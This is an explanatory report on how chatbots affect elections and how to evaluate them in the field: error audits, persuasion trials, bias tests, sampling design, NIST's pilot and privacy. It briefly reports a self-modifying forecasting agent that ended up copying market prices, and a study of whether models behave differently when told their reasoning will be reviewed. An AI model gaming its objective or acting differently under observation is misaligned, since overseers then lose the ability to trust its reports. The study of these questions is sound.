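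AISI concludes that worries about chatbots in elections may be somewhat exaggerated, and the trial supports this for average beliefs about widely covered issues. It doesn't cover long-term use or data voids, where a chatbot may find only false material. The trial also didn't use the newest chatbots with web search, and many search engines have since added AI summaries, so both sides of the comparison have changed. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, argue that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between women and men.

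### From wrong answers to harm

An error rate doesn't show what people would have believed without the chatbot. A chatbot that gets 12 percent of its answers wrong leaves its users worse informed only if their other sources would have misled them less. Unlike the voting audits, the British trial made that comparison.

Harm also depends on what people do next. Suppose 1,000 voters ask for a registration deadline and 120 get the wrong date. An audit would count 120 errors whether the date was too early or too late. If 70 of those voters are already registered and 30 others check the official website, 20 may act on the mistake. If the date is a week too early, some will register sooner, though a voter who thinks she has missed the deadline may give up. If it is a week too late, all 20 could lose their vote.

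Many people may not check the political information they get from AI. In a 2026 poll reported by anchorchange, 59 percent of voters who used AI for this purpose trusted the answers.

The British trial provides little evidence about this kind of harm. A single false belief about a date can stop someone from voting, but a few such cases would barely change average beliefs about climate policy or crime. Chatbots could therefore leave the public as well informed as search engines do while still causing some people to miss their chance to vote. Fears based only on error rates are probably too strong for general political knowledge, but the trial gives no reason to dismiss them for voting procedures.

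Accurate answers can also have unwanted effects. Researchers at Yale and Rutgers had 1,912 people read summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968 (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*). Some people read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, and all the summaries were factually accurate. The readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale where 5 was the most liberal.

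| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to take a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, told to take a liberal view | 3.67 |

All four would have scored full marks on a benchmark of factual accuracy. The difference between the effects of Wikipedia and standard GPT-4o on readers is small, and the study measured it immediately after reading, for only two events. Wikipedia isn't a perfectly neutral baseline either, so the study shows that the two sources affect readers differently, but not how slanted each is.

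### Persuasion in paid experiments and in elections

Chatbots can change opinions much more when instructed to persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In the first experiment, which used an earlier GPT-4o, about 40 percent of the effect remained a month later.

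A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so a test of single messages would underestimate how persuasive a model is in conversation. Telling the models to use facts and evidence increased persuasion the most, but it also made them less accurate. The March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time with that instruction and 78 percent with other instructions. Giving the models personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than half a point on average.

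These results seem to conflict with the British trial, where instructions to persuade made no difference. The trial compared a persuasive chatbot with an ordinary one and measured beliefs about facts among people who were researching a question. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a persuasive chatbot with no persuasive conversation and measured opinions. Either difference could explain the apparent conflict.

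Newer experiments have also found large effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm changed people's views by 6.9 points in written conversations, and AI changed them by 5.9 points more. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports that chatbots in another experiment moved voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

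People in such experiments have agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for pay, whereas a campaign first has to get voters to do so. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its estimates. In two American experiments with 10,417 people, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as campaign-style videos. In the first, the chatbots and the videos each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. After adding the cost of reaching voters, the team estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that campaigns could expand those methods much more easily.

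The number of people reached can matter more than the size of the effect. If 1 percent of voters had such a conversation and support rose by 13 points among them, support in the whole electorate would rise by 0.13 points, and by less once the effect faded. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. This is evidence that some voters were exposed, but not of how many votes the messages changed.

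Changes in opinion may not predict changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with 14,779 people in which chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but there was no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A persuasion score based on opinions therefore has the same weakness as a benchmark that hasn't been shown to predict behaviour outside the test.

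There is very little evidence about whether chatbots affect how people vote. In the British survey, 60 percent of people who had used chatbots for political information felt no influence on how they intended to vote, but people may not notice when something influences them. According to Luettgau and colleagues, field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour are extremely sparse. The experiments show that chatbots can persuade people who pay attention to them, but not that chatbots have changed the result of an election.

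### What outsiders can check in company bias tests

AI companies can examine user conversations that outside researchers cannot see. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of text answers without web search. A version of GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased) on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinions, covering one side more than the other, and refusing unnecessarily. OpenAI also estimated from real use that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*.

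That percentage is so low partly because it covers all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 3.9 percent of responses were political, as in Zu's logs, 0.01 percent of all responses would equal about 0.26 percent of the political ones. If elections made up 0.16 percent of use and all the biased responses concerned elections, about 6 percent of election responses would be biased. These figures are only illustrations, because Zu counted conversations instead of responses and used other services. The number of biased answers could also be large. ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.01 percent of that is 1.8 million.

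OpenAI's figure is an upper limit, so the true number may be much lower. Outsiders can't check it without the conversations, the sampling method and the grader's decisions. They can only question the definition of bias and run their own prompts.

Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides, is easier to check. eWeek's *Anthropic* notes that the company published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so other researchers can repeat the test or replace the Claude grader with another model. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports the November 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent), Grok 4 (96 percent), two Claude models (95 percent), GPT-5 (89 percent) and Llama 4 (66 percent).

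Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and the original grader differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as fair, and differences of a point or two between the leading models mean little.

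User ratings are a way to check models without company data, but they don't all agree. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of research by Hall and two co-authors. In the British survey, 62 percent of people who had used chatbots for political information considered them neutral.

Anthropic's test also focuses on US politics and single prompts, according to the summary site Plushcap, so it leaves out follow-up questions and stored history. Suppose a chatbot with memory turned on leans one point towards the Democrats for Democratic users and one point towards the Republicans for Republican users. With equal numbers of each, its average slant would be zero. A test of paired prompts without user history could give it a perfect score even though every user got answers favouring their own party.

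## Ways to evaluate in the field, across places and over time

Outside researchers mostly cannot see users' real conversations with chatbots, so they have to collect answers directly from the products, in the relevant places and on the relevant dates. This method, called field evaluation or in-the-wild evaluation, tests deployed systems under real conditions of place, time, language, account and use.

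### A procedure for collecting answers

Suppose that several universities want to know how often chatbots give voters wrong information about voting procedure. They plan to collect answers during the two months before a general election, in a country with two official languages. They could work as follows:

1. Decide whose questions the result should describe, such as those of all eligible voters who ask a chatbot how to vote. Take the questions from search suggestions, election hotlines and donated conversations, and keep people's own wording.
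2. List the places, languages, types of account and access surfaces that these voters use, and sample from the list at random. Include free accounts, logged-out use and search pages.
3. Write down the grading rules and the main comparisons before collecting anything. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, evaluators also define success in terms of both the measurements and their uncertainty.
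4. Collect answers on a schedule, with more rounds near deadlines. Put each question to all the systems at the same time, and ask some questions twice in a row to measure ordinary randomness.
5. Save each full answer with its time, place, account type and displayed model name. Save copies of the pages it links to, because their owners may change them.
6. Have someone who knows the local rules record each correct answer, its official source and the dates on which it holds. Two graders who can't see which system wrote an answer then mark it against that record.
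7. Report the error rate for each system and language with its margin of error, and state how many answers failed to load or were impossible to grade.

Collecting equal numbers of answers in each language gives the team enough data on the smaller language. To get an overall error rate, the team then has to weight each language by its share of real questions.

The answer key needs to show when each answer was correct, in case a rule changes during the study. If a court extends the registration deadline on September 25, a chatbot that gave the old deadline on September 20 was right at the time. A grader who checks the official website in October would mark that answer wrong.

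### How many answers are enough?

If each of n independent answers has a chance p of being wrong, the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A team needs 299 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error at least once if it occurs 1 percent of the time, and 2,995 answers if it occurs 0.1 percent of the time. Testing five chatbots in two languages for 1 percent errors takes 299 answers for each combination of chatbot and language, or 2,990 in total.

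Answers from volunteers are not independent. Someone who asks 20 questions does so from one account in one place, and in one style of writing, so the answers will tend to be good or bad together. If each volunteer supplies m answers and the correlation between answers from the same volunteer is ρ, then

equivalent number of independent answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With 1,000 answers from 50 volunteers and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same volunteer, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 2.9, or about 345. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, instead of the 1.9 found by treating all the answers as independent.

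| Volunteers | Answers each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 459 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 714 |

Recruiting more people therefore helps much more than asking the same people for more answers. At this correlation, 50 volunteers can never provide more information than 500 independent answers would, however many questions each one answers.

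The same formula applies when researchers repeat a question every day. If the correlation between answers on different days is 0.9, a hundred daily answers to one question provide only as much information about a chatbot's overall error rate as about 1.1 independent answers. But repetition is very useful for measuring change. With that correlation, asking the same questions in two rounds cuts the standard error of the difference between rounds to about a third of what it would be with new questions in the second round.

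### Twelve models over four months

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, used this kind of repetition from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the presidential election and asked each one once plainly and once with each of 21 additions, such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". This made 12,606 prompts, and they added 32 questions from general benchmarks. They sent most of the prompts every day and the rest every week.

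Eight of the 12 models had no web access, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The other four were Perplexity's model, which searched the web itself, and versions of those three that the team connected to Google Search.

The team asked two main kinds of question so that it could tell changes in a model from changes in the news. The campaign should not have affected the answers to 158 questions, such as one about a candidate's voting record before 2024, but it could have affected the answers to the other 415, such as which candidate voters trusted on the economy. If answers to both kinds change on the same day, the company has probably changed the model.

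The team compared thousands of differently worded answers using software that turns each text into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to that question over the whole period. This method can show that an answer has changed, but not whether it has become more or less accurate.

Some models' answers changed abruptly and stayed changed. GPT-4o's answers changed this way on October 2, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from the May version of the model to the August version. Other abrupt changes, on September 3 and September 24, have no known cause. The September 3 change affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro.

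Cen and colleagues suggest that companies may have updated their systems or election safeguards without announcing it. A change in the team's own software could also explain what happened on September 3. Two competing companies would be unlikely to alter their models on the same day, and the team had requested fixed, dated versions of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so it was evidently working on its setup.

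Most of the changes were small. Before September 3, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the popular vote stated that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards, a typical one stated that it was "not confirmed" that Harris and Donald Trump would be the nominees. Both answers were out of date, because Harris had won the nomination in early August, so a daily accuracy score would have shown no change.

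Answers also varied from day to day for no apparent reason, even when models had no web access and randomness was set to zero. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied more than Claude 3 Haiku. So a researcher who compares one answer from September with one from October can't assume that a difference reflects an update.

The models connected to search often varied more than those without it, as one would expect. But to save money, the team limited every answer to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and many of the search-connected models used up the limit by restating the question. This made Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search look unusually stable, and it may explain an abrupt change in the search-connected GPT-4o in mid-October. Reading a few dozen complete answers before the study began would probably have revealed the problem.

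Cen and colleagues also asked the models which candidate best fitted descriptions such as "competent" or "charismatic". After Harris's nomination, the models on average chose Joe Biden less often for almost every description. "Charismatic" moved mostly to Harris, while "competent" and "decisive" moved mostly to Trump. The team doesn't claim that the nomination caused these shifts. Eight of the 11 models in that average had no web access and couldn't have learned of the nomination, so any effect of the news must have come from the other three.

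The study cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. It did not cover the chatbots that most voters use. Chatbot websites limited the number of messages, and their answers could draw on earlier chats, so the team would have had to create new accounts every day.

A fixed list of questions also goes out of date. The team was already asking about Biden and Trump when Biden left the race on July 21. It added Harris two days later but kept the questions about Biden so the series would stay comparable. A later panel could combine a fixed core of questions with a small new set each week and report the two separately.

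### Choosing a design

A panel is one of several ways to collect answers over time or in many places, and earlier studies of chatbots and politics have used the others.

| Design | Example | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated panel | Cen and colleagues' 12 models | About $45,000 in fees and credits | Questions go out of date |
| Volunteers' own accounts | Princeton's audit of 160 ChatGPT users | Recruiting people and building a browser extension | Volunteers may differ from other users |
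| Automated website audit | Wang and colleagues' test of seven chatbots | Software that needs repair when a website changes | Test accounts have no real history |
| Donated conversations | The WildChat collection | Obtaining consent and removing personal details | Only some people are willing to share |
| Locally written test | ISD's questions for ten US states | Local experts for every place | Different questions make places hard to compare |
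| Field trial with participants | The UK AI Security Institute's trial | Participants' pay and months of work | Results may arrive after companies replace the models |

Donated conversations are the best evidence of what people ask and how they ask it, but they are an inefficient way to find election errors. Elections came up in about 0.16 percent of WildChat conversations. At that rate, a researcher would need about 187,000 donated conversations to get 299 about elections, though fewer would be enough in the last weeks of a campaign. Researchers also can't rerun a donor's conversation with one detail changed, so they can't easily tell whether a bad answer came from the user's wording, the account's history or chance.

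Combining designs avoids some of these problems. Donated conversations can supply realistic questions for a cheap daily panel. When the panel's answers change, researchers can put the same questions to the chatbot websites, and then ask volunteers to try them in accounts with real histories. Changes in an API-only panel shouldn't be the only trigger for these checks, because a company can change its chatbot without changing the model behind it.

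### Tests written by local people

Siddarth argues in *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, written for the Collective Intelligence Project, that companies and universities cannot write good tests for every country and subject. The project is looking for ways to involve the public, subject experts and people from particular regions in evaluation. Siddarth distinguishes "contextual" tests, which measure performance in a particular field or culture, from tests of general ability and of dangerous behaviour.

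Local knowledge can help evaluators find political differences that a test of fairness between Democrats and Republicans would miss. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched one of two Hungarian parties, Fidesz or Tisza. Gemini explicitly recommended voting for Fidesz when given the Fidesz beliefs, but made no explicit recommendation when given the Tisza beliefs. ChatGPT made no explicit recommendation for either set, although the chatbots' detailed analyses still guided the user. The organisation uses the work to campaign for enforcement of EU rules on platforms and AI, so a repeat of the test by a group with no stake in those rules would be useful.

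Local authors can also make mistakes in scoring. CORDA's *election_integrity* is a small public test with 24 tasks about American elections, some of them repeated for imagined users such as a first-time voter or a journalist. One task asks how to cast a fraudulent vote without getting caught. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused, but an automatic scorer repeatedly gave them zero with the note "expected refusal; answered". Seven of the ten failures the site lists for closer inspection are such correct refusals. A second scorer, an LLM judge, gave the refusals high marks.

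CORDA publishes the answers next to the scores, so any reader can spot the fault, which would not be visible from the overall score of 0.78 alone. The site also labels the sources behind many of its answer keys "unverified". Before using a local test to compare chatbots, its authors should have a second person check the key and read every answer that scored zero.

### Adding people to the test

Even a well-written test question doesn't show what a voter does with the answer. In *Reality Check* (May 2025), Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues argued that AI evaluation concentrates too much on first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, and should also measure second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using a system. In elections, one such effect might be that voters stop checking official websites because a chatbot has usually been right.

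In one proposed type of test, hundreds or thousands of people would use AI systems over days or weeks. Evaluators would randomly assign people to versions of a system without telling them which one they had, record the conversations, and ask people what they did next. Separate groups would try to make the system fail, a practice called red teaming. Thousands of people will ask questions that no developer could have predicted, so memorised test answers would be much less of a problem than in a benchmark.

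Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of work is slow and expensive. They suggest shared testing hubs, where organisations bring questions, members of the public take part, and independent specialists run the tests. The proposal is reasonable, but it comes from a position paper that reports no trial of a hub. The field tests would also take place in a "simulated sandbox", which is safer but loses part of the real setting, since a voter in a sandbox isn't trying to vote.

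*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) divides field evaluation into six stages. Evaluators find out what worries people in a particular setting, plan how to observe it, run the tests, analyse the results, explain them to the people who must act on them, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses. The aim is for sites to share definitions and measurements so that their local results can be compared.

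The paper gives the example of a school where teachers and pupils might rely too heavily on a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into observable behaviour, such as teachers reviewing content less often. An election office could similarly count how many people open the official page after a chatbot gives them a deadline. The school is only an illustration, so CIRCLE has not yet been shown to produce comparable results at different sites. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that many teams could not sustain such work alone. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, has since set out field-testing and red-teaming activities that follow the framework.

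### NIST's pilot of three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a version of this approach. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan travel. NIST chose these harmless tasks to stand in for serious risks. Spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and invented travel routes represented false statements made with confidence.

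NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary testers who used them for as long as they liked. The testers then rated the information and reported, for example, how likely they were to take the recommended trip. Seven annotators also judged 508 conversations.

NIST's (2025) example scores use a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. The field-testing score includes the testers' own ratings and some extra annotator questions. The last column, calculated from NIST's figures, leaves these out and averages the scores on the five annotator questions used in both kinds of test.

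| Application | Fixed prompts | Field testing | Field testing, same five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (travel) | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| B (television) | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| C (meals) | 6.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In the pilot, the travel application looked much safer with fixed prompts than with real users, while the meal planner looked much riskier. But each fixed test had only three to eight prompts, and some of the meal planner's were odd, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". A few such prompts could account for much of the gap, so the pilot is weak evidence of how much fixed tests and field tests usually differ.

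The pilot also shows that long conversations are hard to grade. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators couldn't decide in 111 cases. Annotators in an election audit would face the same difficulty whenever a chatbot gave the right deadline early in a conversation and a confusing qualification later.

NIST's definition of a rule violation would suit elections well because it covers both withholding permitted information and releasing prohibited information. A chatbot would fail if it invented a polling place or refused to help a voter find the real one. However, none of the pilot's tasks was political, and NIST accessed the applications through APIs, so the tests ran in a test environment rather than on the products' own websites.

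NIST continued this work in August 2026 with a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a general method for assessing the real-world effects of AI, and took comments until October 6. On September 18, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, which election researchers could adapt to their own tasks.

### Free Systems' network of researchers

NIST took more than a year to get from its pilot plan to published results. Free Systems, the lab that Hall founded at Stanford, wants to work much faster. In April 2026, it announced a network of researchers on four continents who would test new models "in the wild, as fast as the models arrive". They would study how benchmark results hold up in real elections, under authoritarian governments and in policy disputes. They need little equipment: subscriptions to a coding agent and keys that give access to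 many models through OpenRouter.

The announcement describes five projects, and for each one it separates finished work from plans.

| Researcher's base | Done or under way in April 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | The study of voting advice in Japan | Similar studies in other democracies, and an "information access audit" |
| Kigali | A demonstration in which three AI agents commit to forecasts before seeing one another's | Protection against corrupted data |
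| Singapore | A forecasting agent that rewrites its own code, and ended up copying market prices | Sources of information that the market lacks |
| Palo Alto | An experiment on whether models behave differently when told that people will review their reasoning | Using the results to judge whether such reviews could help govern AI |
| Palo Alto | A platform that puts prediction markets into a common format | A common language for their contracts |

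Only the Japanese study tested political advice during a real election. The network has shown that it can run one such study quickly, but not yet that researchers in several countries can apply the same method and get comparable results. OpenRouter also gives access only to models, so testing the chatbots built on them would still require volunteers or website audits.

The planned information access audit grew out of Miyazaki and Hall's suspicion that Japanese newspapers' blocks on AI crawlers had skewed the models' recommendations. The announcement does not set out a method. A convincing audit would record which outlets block AI crawlers, which appear in each search, and how much of their text reaches the model. It would also compare recommendations made with and without the blocked articles, which the Japanese study did not do. Hall's Free Systems update in July 2026 doesn't mention the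 audit, so it is best regarded as a plan.

Hall publishes new research every week because companies change their models so quickly. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall argued for doing both this fast research and slower research that other scholars examine closely. A result about a model is most useful while people are still using that model. Publishing data quickly can also bring quick scrutiny. When Hall released data on political fundraising emails in July, two other people published their own analyses within an hour.

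A striking result from a fast study can spread before anyone has tested the explanation. In the same interview, Hall said that "all of the models" told left-of-centre users in Japan to vote for the Communist Party. In the study, one of the five models gave that advice to only about 29 percent of left-leaning profiles. Researchers who publish a fast study should include the prompts, the models' answers and their own main doubts, so that others can check it with a slower one.

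### Privacy, access and safety

Field researchers collect more sensitive material than benchmark authors do. A conversation about voting can reveal a person's politics, health or immigration status, and it may mention relatives who never agreed to take part. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, so researchers generally need explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use them. People who donate conversations should be able to read and delete them before sending them, and software on their own devices can remove names first. Researchers can publish the questions and grades while keeping the full conversations under restricted access.

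Companies' terms of service often forbid automated collection from their websites. In 2020, a US federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms is not by itself a crime under the federal anti-hacking law, but a company can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had used a volunteer browser extension to study political advertising, citing privacy. An audit that depends on one company's tolerance could end the same way in the last week of a campaign. If researchers ask permission first, the company could learn which accounts are testing it and treat them differently.

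The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including risks to elections. With real usage data, researchers could weight their questions by what people ask. The Act gives access only to data from services that the European Commission has designated. Approval can take longer than an election campaign, so researchers who want data for a particular vote need to apply well beforehand.

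In repressive states, testers risk more than a closed account. Someone who asks a local chatbot about a banned protest may leave a record tied to their phone number, on servers that the police can search. A virtual private network can hide where the person is, but not who owns the account, and some governments punish people for using one. Researchers outside the country can ask the forbidden questions in its languages, but they can't be sure that users inside the country would get the same answers. The Oversight Board took this approach in English, sending all its requests from Australia.

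Testers inside the country could safely ask harmless questions, such as the date of a public holiday, to check whether the service behaves differently there. That would reveal general differences but not political blocks. If researchers can measure those blocks only by putting a tester at risk of arrest, they should leave them unmeasured and report the gap. They should also avoid publishing exact times and places that could identify someone. Schwartz and colleagues call for formal protections for everyone who takes part, including psychological support for red teamers who may have to read violent or abusive material.

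### Can anyone repeat the result?

Field evaluations are hard to repeat. By the time a second team tries, the company may have updated its chatbot, the web pages will have changed and the election may be over. Nobody can rerun the Washington Post's voter-guide test on Alexa while Amazon has the feature paused. A company can also dispute a finding by claiming that the original testers made a mistake.

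Saving the evidence answers part of this objection. If the first team has kept the full answers, the linked pages and a dated answer key, a second team can regrade the answers and find errors in the scoring. Regrading can't show that the chatbot would have given most voters the same answers. To show that, the first team needs to plan for a large enough sample and some repeated questions from the start.

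Fixed tests are also hard to repeat exactly, though less so than field studies. Companies withdraw old models, and Cen and colleagues found unexplained variation even with randomness set to zero. Schwartz and colleagues list unstable model versions and missing experimental details among the causes of poor reproducibility in machine learning. They point to practices that social scientists adopted after many of their results failed to replicate, such as registering the analysis in advance and testing whether other reasonable choices would change the result.

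Researchers can also repeat the collection while it is still possible, by having two teams work in the same weeks, each choosing its own accounts and graders. If each team collects 500 independent answers and they find error rates of 8 and 9 percent, the result is probably sound. If the rates are 8 and 15 percent, the difference is too large to be chance, and the teams can grade each other's answers to find out whether the accounts or the graders caused it.
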